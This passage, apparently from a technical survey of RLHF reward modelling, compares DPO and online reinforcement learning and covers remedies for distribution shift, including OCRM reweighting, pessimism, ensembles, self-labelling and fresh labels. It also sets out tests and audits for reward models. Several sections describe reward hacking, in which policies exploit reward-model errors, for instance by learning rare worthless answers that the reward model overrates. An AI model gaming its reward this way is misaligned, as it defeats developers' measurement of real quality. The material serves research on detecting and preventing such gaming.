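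Suppose the starting model gives an ordinary answer, worth 0.5, 99.9% of the time, and a persuasive but worthless one 0.1% of the time. The reward model scores the ordinary answer correctly but gives the worthless one a 1. Its average error on the starting model's answers is just 0.001. The formula for the best policy then gives these results:

| β | Worthless answers | True average reward |
|---|---|---|
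| 0.2 | 1% | 0.49 |
| 0.1 | 13% | 0.44 |
| 0.05 | 96% | 0.02 |

Halving β twice turns a harmless error into near-total failure. A validation set of 500 answers from the starting model would very likely contain no worthless answers, so the reward model would appear perfect.

### Why reinforcement learning still helps

Despite these risks, a frozen reward model often produces a better policy than DPO does from the same labels. This is surprising, because the reward model contains no information about human preferences beyond what is in the corpus, and sampling from the policy adds no new judgements. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy et al., 2025) proves that the two methods give the same policy under ideal conditions, mainly that the policy and the reward model can express the same reward functions and that training finds the exact optimum.

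They then tested whether the two methods differed in practice, using Pythia models and TL;DR. To keep the comparison fair, they used the same loss (DPO), starting model, labels and settings for both. In the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, a frozen reward model ranked them, and the policy trained on the best and worst. GPT-4o compared the resulting summaries with human ones.

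| Training | Win rate, 1.4 billion parameters | Win rate, 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| DPO on the corpus | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Online DPO from the starting model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| DPO on the corpus, then online DPO | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Online training did better at both model sizes without any new human labels. More training can't explain the improvement, since a second pass of ordinary DPO took the smaller model only to 52.2%. A larger spread of scores, which Razin and colleagues linked to faster training, can't explain it either, because the policy was trained only on which summary was best and which was worst.

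Swamy and colleagues also present evidence against three other explanations: that online training keeps the policy closer to the reference model, that fresh samples make the optimisation easier, and that a reward model can learn from a wider range of data than a policy can. They don't rule these out as contributing factors. Their own explanation is that judging is often simpler than writing. A reward model might learn from a few thousand pairs to mark down any name that isn't in the original post, while a policy trained with DPO has to learn to apply the same rule to every word it chooses. Reinforcement learning searches only the policies that are best under some simple rule of judgement, a much smaller set than all possible policies. "Simple" has to describe the learned rule, not the network, since reward models are usually at least as large as the policy.

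Some evidence also suggests that staying close to the reference model matters. Song and colleagues added a KL penalty to DPO, calculated on fresh samples from the policy, without a reward model or new labels. On TL;DR, this raised the win rate from 42.2% to 46.4% for a 1.4-billion-parameter model and from 44.4% to 50.5% for a 2.8-billion-parameter one. It also cut the KL divergence by 40% and 29%, respectively. The results still fell short of full RLHF, so they concede that coverage may not be the whole explanation and suggest that a separate reward model may generalise better.

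A frozen reward model does not always have an advantage. Ackermann and colleagues compared the methods on six combinations of policy and task, and used the gold model to measure how often each policy beat the reference responses.

| Policy and task | Starting model | DPO | Reinforcement learning, frozen reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 17.8% | 43.7% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 31.6% | 76.1% | 80.5% |
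| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 28.1% | 64.8% | 47.3% |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 27.5% | 70.3% | 64.9% |
| Pythia 1B, chat | 12.5% | 12.4% | 21.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, chat | 39.3% | 67.6% | 66.1% |

Each method won three times. Only the first row averages several runs, and the methods used different losses and settings, so some of the differences may come from tuning.

Ackermann and colleagues also varied the number of labels for the smallest policy. DPO did better than reinforcement learning when labels were scarce, but worse when there were more. This fits poorly with Swamy and colleagues' explanation, which implies that learning a simple reward model first should need less data. One possible reason is that a reward model trained on too few labels makes mistakes that reinforcement learning then amplifies, whereas DPO does not use a reward model to score new responses. Repeating Swamy and colleagues'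 controlled comparison with different numbers of labels would test this.

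## Correcting the reward model as the policy changes

Once the policy's responses differ from those in the corpus, a developer can refit the reward model to old labels, make its scores more conservative, have models label the new responses, or pay people to label them. Only paying people adds new human judgements, and it costs far more than the other options.

### Reweighting old labels

Ackermann and colleagues proposed Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling (OCRM), which refits the reward model for the current policy without new labels or samples. It uses importance weighting, a standard statistical technique, to emphasise the old pairs that the current policy would be most likely to write. If π₁ is the starting model, which wrote the corpus, and π is the current policy, the weight on a pair is

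w = [π(y_w|x) · π(y_l|x)] / [π₁(y_w|x) · π₁(y_l|x)].

The labeller's choice cancels out of this ratio because it depends only on the two texts, whichever model wrote them. On average, the weighted loss on the old corpus equals the ordinary loss on labelled pairs from the current policy. Refitting the reward model after every policy update would cost too much, so OCRM works in stages:

1. Fit a reward model to labelled pairs from the starting model, as usual.
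2. Train the policy against it with PPO for 100,000 samples.
3. Calculate w for every pair in the corpus, using the policy as it now stands.
4. Retrain the reward model on the same pairs, multiplying each pair's loss by its weight.
5. Make the current policy the new reference for the KL penalty, reset PPO's running estimate of expected reward, and return to step 2.

The retraining is cheap. A run with three stages took 653 minutes, compared with 549 for ordinary PPO.

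Ackermann and colleagues prove a bound on the error that remains. With probability at least 1 − δ, the retrained reward model's expected loss on the current policy's pairs exceeds the lowest achievable loss by at most

4W · R_N + W · C · √(2 ln(2/δ) / N),

where N is the number of labels, W the largest possible weight and C the largest possible loss on one pair. R_N measures how easily the reward model can fit random noise, and it shrinks as N grows. Unlike the error of a frozen reward model, this one disappears with unlimited labels. But W multiplies both terms, and W can be enormous.

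Suppose the current policy gives each token of a 200-token response a probability 2% higher than the starting model did. The ratio for the whole response is 1.02^200, or about 52, and for a pair of such responses it is about 2,750. If the other 9,999 pairs in a corpus each have a weight of 1, this pair accounts for more than a fifth of the total weight. The developer would need about 7.6 million (2,750²) times as many labels to keep the second term of the bound as small as it would be with W = 1.

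The usual remedy is to flatten the weights by raising them to a power η between 0 and 1. With η = 0.1, the weight of 2,750 becomes 2.2. Up to a constant factor, the loss is then the loss on pairs drawn from a distribution proportional to π₁^(1−η) · π^η, rather than from the current policy. When η is small, this distribution stays close to the starting model.

In their language-model experiments, Ackermann and colleagues used η = 0.001, which flattens a weight of 2,750 to 1.008. They also capped each weight at 10 before flattening, so no final weight could exceed 1.003. A pair still keeps about 95% of its weight even if the current policy is e^50 times less likely to write it than the starting model was.

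The method nevertheless performed well. The table shows how often the gold reward model scored each policy's response above the reference response. WPO is a version of DPO that gives more weight to pairs that are more likely under the current policy, and RLP-SPG retrains the reward model on automatically generated labels. The chat prompts come from a shortened version of the AlpacaFarm dataset.

| Policy and task | DPO | WPO | PPO or GRPO | RLP-SPG | OCRM, two stages | OCRM, three stages |
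|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, TL;DR | 43.7% | 47.0% | 62.9% | 57.1% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, TL;DR | 76.1% | 77.1% | 80.5% | 72.8% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B, TL;DR | 64.8% | 64.5% | 47.3% | – | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B, TL;DR | 70.3% | 71.5% | 64.9% | – | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Pythia 1B, chat | 12.4% | 10.9% | 21.3% | 23.6% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, chat | 67.6% | 64.5% | 66.1% | 60.8% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

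OCRM also worked when GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold model as both labeller and judge. The win rate on TL;DR was 57.0% with PPO and 70.4% with three stages of OCRM.

With weights so close to 1, the reweighting probably explains little of this. In a single run on TL;DR, two stages of OCRM scored 68.6%, barely more than the 67.5% that PPO reached when the researchers moved only the KL reference. A third stage of OCRM raised the result to 71.7%. The researchers did not test a reward model retrained with equal weights, so the ablations don't show whether the weights helped. The toy problem, in which a policy picks points on a plane, is better evidence for importance weighting. There the researchers used the full weights, and the policy came close to the optimum in three stages while ordinary PPO stalled.

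Even perfect weights add no information about responses that the corpus doesn't contain. Suppose the starting model produces some kind of response once in a million samples. A corpus of 10,000 pairs holds 20,000 responses, so there is a 98% chance that this kind never appears. If the policy later produces it half the time, its weight should be huge, but there is no pair to apply it to. OCRM also needs the starting model's probability for every response, so it can't use forum posts or most public corpora.

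Krishna and Sahoo (2024), in *Solving the Inverse Alignment Problem for Efficient RLHF*, avoid the need for probabilities by selecting old pairs whose style resembles the policy's current outputs. They picked 2,000 pairs from about 75,000 before each of two rounds of training a small GPT-2 model. With Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge, the policies from the second round won 53% to 59% of comparisons against a policy trained by ordinary PPO on 2,000 records, and 41% to 55% against one trained on all 75,000. This method works with text from any source, but it too can only use responses that someone has already labelled.

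### Caution where data are thin

If the reward model must score responses unlike those in its corpus, a developer can at least lower the scores it gives them. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, distinguish two ways that sparse data mislead training. In Type I reward hacking, the policy learns to give a poor response that looks good by chance because it appears only a few times in the corpus. In Type II, the policy stops giving a good response that looks bad for the same reason.

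Suppose response A is worth 1 and response C is worth 0. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a labeller picks C over A 27% of the time. If C appears in only one comparison in the corpus and wins it, the loss keeps falling as C's score rises above A's, even if thousands of other comparisons show that A is good.

Rashidinejad and Tian prove that this can happen to DPO and several of its variants with only three possible responses and rewards between 0 and 1. DPO has at least about a 10% chance of losing more than 0.15 in average reward through Type I, for any corpus size and any β. It can lose more than 0.1 through Type II even when the starting model was already the best available policy. Staying close to the starting model doesn't prevent either problem, because the corpus may come from elsewhere and cover the starting model's responses poorly.

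The classic defence against overrated responses is pessimism, which lowers the scores of responses with little evidence behind them. For example, a developer could subtract 1/√n from a response's estimated reward, where n is the number of comparisons it appears in. If A has an estimate of 1.0 from 1,000 comparisons and C has 1.5 from one, the adjusted scores are 0.97 and 0.5, so A ranks higher. A would still rank higher if C were really better, so pessimism can make the error worse when a response is already underrated.

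Rashidinejad and Tian's method, POWER-DL, tries to handle both. It trains the policy directly on pairs, using a pessimistic estimate of the reward and replacing the penalty for leaving the starting model with a bonus for varied responses. They prove that a policy trained with this objective competes with the best policy the corpus covers well. The method also adjusts the preference labels during training so that untrustworthy pairs gradually stop influencing the policy, to protect good responses that lost by chance. Across four combinations of model and data, it beat DPO by 4.5 to 13.0 points on AlpacaEval 2 and by 3.1 to 11.5 on Arena-Hard, without much loss in mathematics.

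Another option is to penalise departures from the reference model more strongly. χPO, one of the DPO variants that Rashidinejad and Tian analyse, does this by replacing log z with z + log z, where z is the policy's probability for a response divided by the reference model's. This penalises large ratios much more heavily. In the earlier example of a rare, worthless answer that the reward model overrates, the best policy at β = 0.05 gives that answer 96% of the time under the KL penalty and about 0.9% of the time under the stronger one. The stronger penalty would hold back a rare answer that deserved its high score just as much. χPO's theoretical guarantee also assumes that the starting model wrote the corpus, and Rashidinejad and Tian show that without this assumption χPO can fail in the same two ways.

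Counting comparisons doesn't work for a neural network, because almost every response is unique. Developers can instead train an ensemble of reward models and treat disagreement among them as a sign that data is scarce. Using the lowest score in the ensemble is pessimistic, while using the mean only averages out errors.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, simulated four rounds of labelling and tried taking the mean or the minimum score from an ensemble of the reward models from successive rounds. With reward models of 70 million parameters, the mean was not significantly better than the latest reward model alone. With 160 million parameters, both the mean and the minimum improved a lot, and by the fourth round they came close to the best method, a single reward model trained on all the labels. Each extra member increases the compute needed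 for scoring. An ensemble also can't reveal a mistake that all its members share, and members trained on the same labels are likely to share mistakes.

### Letting models label the new responses

Self-labelling gives the reward model examples of what the policy now writes, but the labels come from models. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) alternates between two steps. It first improves the policy with DPO, using the policy's own responses ranked by the current reward model. It then retrains the reward model on pairs of responses from before and after that improvement, labelling the newer response as better.

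The newer response is not always better, so Shi and colleagues added two safeguards. They keep the version of the policy that most often beats its predecessor, and stop if it wins less than 60% of the time. They also drop pairs in which the newer response scores much lower than the older one. To preserve what the reward model has already learned, they mix in the pairs it ranked for the first policy update.

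This method raised the length-adjusted win rate of the policy, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on AlpacaEval 2 from 23.1% to 54.1%. Three rounds of DPO with a frozen reward model raised it to 47.2%. The reward model's average on RewardBench rose from 84.7 to 87.0. Nearly all of that gain came from reasoning, which rose from 86.4 to 95.7, while its scores on ordinary chat and safety fell at first and ended no higher than they started. The retrained reward model was also better for training a different policy, a Mistral model, which scored 46.8% instead of 42.0%.

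Mutual-Taught may reinforce the reward model's errors. Suppose the reward model scores confident language too highly. The policy becomes more confident, the method labels the newer, more confident responses as better, and training on those labels makes the reward model score confidence even higher. Both safeguards rely on the old reward model's scores, so neither would catch the error. A retrained discriminator lowers the scores for whatever the policy exaggerates, whereas Mutual-Taught raises them. GPT-4 judged the final responses, so the gains are not just higher scores from the reward model itself. But the policy had only two updates, and Shi and colleagues warn that it may overoptimise if the process continues indefinitely.

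Ackermann and colleagues tested RLP-SPG, a baseline that labels preferences based on agreement among the policy's own responses. In their version, the policy writes ten responses to a prompt, and another model groups those that mean the same thing. If the largest group has at least four members, the method labels a response from that group as preferred to one from outside it. RLP-SPG did worse than ordinary PPO in three of four settings. Agreement can be a reasonable sign of correctness when a question has one right answer, but the most common summary of a Reddit post isn't necessarily the best.

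### Collecting new labels

Ziegler and colleagues collected human labels throughout training. They planned for a total of N labels, with N₀ of them before reinforcement learning began. By the time the policy had written n of its T = 2 million training responses, they wanted

l(n) = N₀ + (N − N₀) · (1 − (1 − n/T)²)

labels. This schedule puts most of the labelling early. Halfway through training, the labellers have supplied 75% of the later labels. If labels fell behind schedule, training paused, and the system kept at least 1,000 requests waiting so that labellers always had work. The researchers retrained the reward model from scratch each time, on all the labels so far, at equal intervals in the number of labels. Retraining was therefore also most frequent early on.

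They ran into three problems. Labelling, fitting the reward model and training the policy all had to run at once, so a bug in any part stopped everything. It was hard to experiment with one part at a time, and they often had to switch to a fixed set of labels to find a fault. Labelling quality was also hard to maintain, because by the time they identified a careless labeller, the reward model might already have learned from that person's answers. They partly blame this for not noticing that labellers were rewarding copied sentences.

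They recommended working in batches instead. A developer labels a batch of the starting model's responses, fits a reward model, freezes it and trains the policy. The developer then labels a batch of the new policy's responses and repeats the process with all the labels collected so far. The developer can take as long as needed to check each batch, and can choose the most informative responses to label.

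OpenAI's next project on summaries, *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, followed this advice. Labellers agreed with the researchers on 77% of pairs, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with one another. Most batches included comparisons between the starting model's summaries and the human references, so that the researchers could detect changes in the labellers' standards. The preference rate stayed about the same throughout.

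The project trained four generations of reward model, on totals of about 10,800, 41,900, 47,100 and 64,700 labels. Only about 14,700 labels in the final set, less than a quarter, involved a summary from a policy trained with reinforcement learning. The others compared summaries by people, supervised models and best-of-n sampling. But one of the policies that supplied thousands of those 14,700 labels had a KL divergence of 19 from the starting model, while the final policies ended at 14 and 18. The last reward model had therefore been trained on text about as far from the starting model as any it had to score. The researchers chose which policies to sample as they went along, so it is unclear how much the fresh labels contributed.

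Anthropic took the same approach with a chatbot in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). According to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), it typically gave labellers new models every week. Few of the first model's responses are very good, and *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) says this is why a reward model trained on them gives unreliable scores at the top of its range. The new rounds supplied many more high-quality responses, and labellers clearly preferred the resulting chatbots to those trained on the original labels alone. One worry was that reinforcement learning makes a policy's responses less varied, which could narrow the range each new batch covers. Human ratings of the chatbots still didn't match the reward models' predictions.

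Wolf and colleagues ran a simulation that separates the benefit of fresh labels from the benefit of more labels. They trained a 410-million-parameter policy, used a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human labellers, and collected preferences on 1,000 prompts in each of four rounds. In the first round, the true score collapsed once the policy's KL divergence passed about 200. A reward model trained only on the fourth round's labels prevented this collapse, even though it used no more labels than the first round's model. Training on all four batches together worked best, partly because it used four times as many labels. The gains faded after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four.

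Wolf and colleagues also found it safest to restart the policy from the starting model in each round, because a policy that continued from its previous version usually couldn't recover once it had overoptimised. OCRM continues from the previous version but kept improving for five stages, possibly because its much stronger KL penalty prevented the policy from overoptimising.

Large developers have adopted parts of these recipes. Llama 2's developers kept using 1.5 million older public comparisons as they added new ones, according to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*. Llama 3 went through several rounds of sampling, supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Ackermann and colleagues note that ProRL, a 2025 method for long runs of reinforcement learning on reasoning, resets the KL reference in the same way as OCRM.

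### Which remedy corrects which fault

Distribution shift and the missing size of preferences are separate faults, and most remedies address only one of them.

| Remedy | What the reward model learns about the policy's new responses | What it learns about the size of preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting or selecting old pairs | Which old pairs matter most now | Nothing new |
| Pessimism and ensembles | To distrust high scores with little evidence | Nothing new |
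| Self-labelling | What they look like, with labels that may be wrong | Nothing reliable |
| Fresh comparisons | Which ones people prefer | Only what rates of disagreement reveal |
| Prices on the old corpus | Nothing directly | How much people value differences between old responses |
| Prices on fresh responses | Which ones people prefer | How much people value differences between them |

Numerical ratings of old responses don't correct distribution shift, as the earlier example about length shows. A straight line fitted to exact ratings of responses of 50 to 150 words would still rise with length, so the reward model would still score a 400-word response higher than a 100-word one. Comparisons between responses of 350 to 450 words would reverse the slope.

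New comparisons of the current policy's responses don't resolve the trade-off between spelling and medical advice. If people agree equally often about both, a reward model trained on those comparisons will still give both improvements the same reward gap.

A developer who is already paying for a fresh batch of labels could also ask the labellers for prices. This would add little cost if Whitfill and Slocum's estimate of the extra time holds for other labellers. None of these experiments has combined fresh labels with prices. The prices would be wasted if the reinforcement learning step then divided each prompt's scores by their standard deviation, as GRPO does.

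## Testing the reward model before and during training

The first figure an approver usually sees is the reward model's accuracy on pairs held out from the corpus. Low accuracy is a good reason to reject the model, but high accuracy is weaker evidence for approving it than it seems. The held-out pairs come from the same writers and labellers as the training pairs, so any shortcut that works across the corpus also raises accuracy on the test. The test also contains none of the responses that the policy will later learn to write.

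*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reports only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy trained with it. Reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among the top reward models of the time, higher scores on the original RewardBench were associated with worse results after RLHF.

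It makes sense to test the reward model first on a public benchmark, which takes almost no effort, then on the policy's own samples, and then for specific faults, and to keep checking it during training.

### RewardBench 2

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a harder benchmark than the original RewardBench and tested whether its scores predict anything useful. The new benchmark has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real chatbot users. For most prompts, the reward model has to score one good response above three bad ones, so random guessing would get 25%. The prompts cover factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several equally good answers. Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower than on the original.

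The benchmark predicted best-of-n results well. When 113 reward models each chose among 16 responses to every prompt from seven standard tests, their results correlated at 0.87 with their benchmark scores. The researchers used a fairly weak model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, to write the responses because stronger models got so many answers right that the choice of reward model made little difference. The correlation may therefore be lower for a strong policy.

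The researchers then trained the same Tulu model with PPO against 17 reward models. The model averaged 54.1 on nine tests before this training, and a version trained with DPO averaged 60.3.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on a Tulu model, with matching training prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Same, but with deliberately reversed labels | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
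| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Built on a Tulu model, with different training prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

The three reward models built on Llama Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and the best best-of-16 results, but barely improved the policy. Among the reward models without reversed labels, the correlation between benchmark score and PPO result was −0.72. A very low score still reliably predicted a poor PPO result, but scores of about 50 or higher were of little use for predicting how PPO would turn out.

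Malik and colleagues conclude that the reward model should come from the same lineage as the policy. The lineages they compared were not very different, since Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct start from the same Llama base model and differ only in their later training. The evidence comes from only three reward models, though the gap remained when the researchers tried a weaker KL penalty. They advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's recipe to their own starting model rather than download that reward model.

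### How well benchmarks predict reinforcement learning

Later studies have mostly confirmed that a reward model's benchmark accuracy is a poor guide to the results of reinforcement learning. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, trained four policies against each of 13 reward models, three times each, using another reward model's scores as the true reward. The rank correlation between accuracy and the gain in true reward stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can match individual users' tastes, reports rank correlations with PPO results of 0.03 and 0.14 for two earlier benchmarks and 0.37 for its own.

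One reason is that some mistakes do no harm. Policy-gradient training generally lowers the probability of responses that score below the policy's current average, so the order of two such responses hardly matters. A mistake can even help, as in a simulation by Shang and colleagues where the best response was worth 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. When the policy was initially much more likely to give the mediocre response, training on the true rewards left it favouring that response for a long time. When the mediocre response was wrongly scored at −1, the policy moved directly to the best one.

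One proposed accuracy measure doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error if every rejected response scores below the policy's average. It usually predicted the results of training better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlations were still weak. Calculating it requires samples from the policy, so the same reward model can pass the test with one policy and fail it with another.

When a reward model writes out its reasoning, that reasoning can be checked too. *R-Align* (2026) counts a verdict as correct only if the reasons also match those in a reference judgement. Ordinary accuracy on three benchmarks correlated at 0.22 to 0.38 with results after reinforcement learning, while the stricter measure correlated at 0.92 to 0.96. These figures probably overstate the stricter measure's advantage, because they come from only a few reward models, some of them trained to do well on that measure,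 and Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference reasons and checked the match. Right verdicts for wrong reasons are still a problem. Training one 14-billion-parameter judge only on its verdicts raised its accuracy from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of verdicts that were right for the right reasons fell from 44.5% to 40.1%.

### The policy's highest-scoring responses

Before training begins, the developer should test the reward model on samples from the starting policy. Li and colleagues recommend checking how well it picks the best sample, because in their work on image captions, higher accuracy on preference pairs didn't always lead to better choices.

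The top scores deserve special attention because, as Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whether or Where?*, best-of-n picks responses from a small part of the score distribution. With n = 64, nearly half the chosen responses come from the top 1% of scores, where errors have almost no effect on average accuracy. In one of their simulations, results got worse as n grew even though the reward model ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

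In best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one the reward model scores highest, the effect of a larger n depends on how the model's errors are distributed. If each score is the true quality plus an independent, normally distributed error, increasing n keeps improving the response chosen. If large errors are somewhat more common, as in a Laplace distribution, the gains level off. If enormous errors are much more common, as in a Student's t-distribution, the highest scores eventually reflect only error, and the response chosen is no better on average than one chosen at random.

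To test for this, a developer can sample 32 responses to each of a few hundred prompts and have people grade the four highest-scoring ones and four chosen at random. If the top four are no better than the random ones, the reward model isn't fit to train against. Gui and colleagues ran a similar check on 65 combinations of task and reward model, and the few failures were all in code generation. They found another failure when they showed a reward model only the answers to mathematics problems, without the questions. Accuracy peaked when the reward model chose from 4 samples and had dropped 6 points by 256, but there was no clear drop when it also saw the question. A passing result applies only to the number of samples tested, and reinforcement learning can move the policy well beyond those samples.

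### A test for the authorship shortcut

If the corpus pairs human texts with model outputs, the reward model may have learned to recognise whether a human or a model wrote a text. The simplest test is to compare poor human texts with good model texts. A reward model that scores content will rate most of the model texts higher, while one that has learned authorship will rate the human texts higher. The test also needs good human texts paired with poor model texts, to catch a bias towards model texts.

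The bias can arise even if nobody labelled authorship. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) examines search models trained on documents labelled only for relevance. The relevant documents differed from the irrelevant ones in fluency and choice of words, much as model-written text differs from human text, so the search models could learn to favour model-written text.

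"Good" and "poor" should be defined by something people can check, such as whether the facts are right. Taste is less suitable, because readers may also be reacting to who wrote the text. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025), 19 annotators correctly identified a text's source 87.6% of the time, and people didn't always prefer the human version, particularly when they couldn't tell which version was human.

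Rewriting gives a more precise measurement. *LLM-REVal* (2025), a study of language models that review scientific papers and favour model-written ones, had a model rephrase human papers one paragraph at a time while keeping the content. A developer can do the same with good and poor texts in both directions. Suppose the average scores come out as follows:

| | Human style | Model style |
|---|---|---|
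| Correct content | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Content with a serious error | 2.1 | 0.3 |

Here, changing the style raises the score by 1.8 points, while correcting the error raises it by only 0.9. The policy would earn more reward for sounding human than for being correct, so the developer should reject this reward model.

A model asked to change a text's style may also fix mistakes, so someone has to check that the content is the same. A text that a model has rewritten "in a human style" is still model-written, so it helps to have people write some of the human versions. It also helps to run a control in which the model rephrases a text without changing its style. If the control changes the reward model's scores just as much, the style isn't the cause.

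### A test of sizes

This test matters if the training method depends on how the sizes of reward gaps compare across prompts. A developer who plans to use best-of-n, or GRPO that divides each prompt's scores by their standard deviation, can skip it.

RewardBench 2 includes 102 questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". They test whether the gap between the lowest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong answer is larger than the spread among the right ones. If the right answers score 2.0, 2.2 and 2.5 and the best wrong answer scores 1.0, the reward model passes, because the gap is 1.0 and the spread is 0.5. Results on these questions can differ widely between reward models with similar overall scores. Of two models trained on the same data, one built on Tulu scored 60.6 and one built on Qwen scored 87.6, although their overall averages were only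 5 points apart.

A fuller test needs a small set of cardinal labels, perhaps prices for 200 pairs, from people whose prices were not used to train the reward model. Whitfill and Slocum also suggest collecting such labels by giving people a fixed budget to spend or having them choose between lotteries. If someone is indifferent between getting response B for certain and a lottery with a 30% chance of A and a 70% chance of C, B lies 30% of the way from C to A in value.

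*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) provides a suitable measure, the Pearson distance correlation. It is the correlation between the absolute true difference in value and the absolute reward gap. It is 1 if the gaps are exactly proportional to the true differences and 0 if the reward model has learned nothing about their size. It ignores which response won, so it has to accompany ordinary accuracy. Each gap must come from two responses to the same prompt, since the level of each prompt's scores is arbitrary. The developer can then compare gaps from different prompts.

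The second measure is how often the reward model gives a larger gap to the pair with the larger price. Consider five pairs that the reward model orders correctly:

| Pair | Price of the improvement | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling | $0.20 | 4.6 |
| Tone | $1 | 1.0 |
| Clarity | $5 | 2.0 |
| Wrong date | $20 | 3.0 |
| Dangerous medical advice | $100 | 4.6 |

Accuracy is 100%, but the correlation is only 0.55. Of the ten possible comparisons between these pairs, the reward model gets six right and three wrong, and one is a tie. That gives a score of 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. Without the medical pair, the correlation falls to 0.06, which shows how much one large price can affect it. A developer should therefore report both measures.

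No reward model can match noisy prices perfectly. Having a second person price the same pairs gives a rough idea of how close a match to expect. If two people's prices correlate at 0.6, a reward model whose predictions correlate with the prices at 0.5 is doing well.

### Labelling fresh pairs during training

All these tests can become out of date once the policy starts to change, so the developer should audit the reward model at set intervals. In each audit, the developer samples two responses from the current policy to each of several hundred new prompts, has people choose the better one without seeing the reward model's scores, and checks how often the reward model agrees. It makes sense to space the audits by KL divergence, since a policy that has hardly changed doesn't need a new one.

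Where a program can check answers, auditing the reward model takes almost no effort. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy on mathematics with a reward model that estimates the probability that an answer is correct. They also checked all 25,600 of the policy's training samples against the true answers, without using the results for training. The estimates differed from actual accuracy by an average of 0.074, about half the error of an ordinary judge built on the same model, and they saw no sign of exploitation over 100 steps. The policy's accuracy rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, almost the same as when the reward came from the true answers.

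The same check showed that the reward model overestimated how often answers were correct when training used only problems that the starting model usually failed. It gave answers an average 0.28 probability of being correct, but only 17% were.

For tasks that need human judgement, suppose the reward model was 78% accurate on the corpus and agrees with people on 62% of 400 fresh pairs. The standard error is

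√(0.62 × 0.38 / 400) = 0.024,

so the 95% interval is 0.62 ± 1.96 × 0.024, or about 57% to 67%. The old figure is far outside it. If the 78% came from 2,000 pairs, the interval for the decline itself is about 11 to 21 points. Chance therefore can't explain the decline. The calculation assumes that each pair has its own prompt, because several pairs from one prompt tend to be right or wrong together.

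### Harder pairs or a worse reward model

A real decline in accuracy doesn't prove that the reward model has become worse at judging. Reinforcement learning makes a policy's responses more alike, so two fresh responses may be closer in quality than two from the corpus, and harder for people to choose between too.

To separate the two explanations, the developer can have the same labellers mark pairs from both sets as clear or close, and compare accuracy within each group. The audit above might break down like this:

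| | Corpus: share of pairs | Corpus: accuracy | Fresh: share of pairs | Fresh: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear difference | 60% | 88% | 30% | 76% |
| Close | 40% | 63% | 70% | 56% |
| All | 100% | 78% | 100% | 62% |

If the fresh pairs had the same mix as the corpus, accuracy on them would be 0.6 × 76% + 0.4 × 56% = 68%. So about 10 points of the 16-point drop come from worse judgement, and the other 6 come from harder pairs. People have to sort the pairs by difficulty, because sorting by the reward model's own score gaps would rely on the scores being tested.

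Agreement between labellers provides another check. If each person picks the generally preferred response with probability p, two people agree with probability a = p² + (1 − p)², which gives

p = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2.

Even a perfect reward model would match a single label only a fraction p of the time. InstructGPT's labellers agreed 73% of the time, which gives a p of 84%. If agreement on the fresh pairs is 60%, p is 72%. An accuracy of 62% is then less bad than it looked, but still well below the limit. When some pairs are harder than others, the true limit is somewhat lower than the formula gives.

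Under the Bradley–Terry model, the average of σ(|gap|) over the pairs is the reward model's predicted accuracy, which can be compared with its measured accuracy. If the fresh pairs are closer in quality and the gaps shrink accordingly, predicted accuracy will fall too. If predicted accuracy stays at 80% while measured accuracy is 62%, the gaps are too large for the responses the model is now scoring.

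### Warning signs

Between audits, the developer has to rely on cheaper signals. None of them proves a fault by itself.

| Sign | Likely cause | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Reward rises while audited quality is flat | The policy is exploiting errors in the reward model | Compare current responses with those from the last good checkpoint |
| Responses keep getting longer | The reward model favours length | Score the same answers with padding added and removed |
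| Style narrows, with the same phrases in many responses | A phrase or format earns reward regardless of the prompt | Remove the phrase and score the responses again |
| KL divergence rises quickly | β is too small for the scale of the scores, or the task needs a large change | Bring the next audit forward |
| A few scores are far above the rest | Rare, large errors in the reward model | Have people read the highest-scoring responses |

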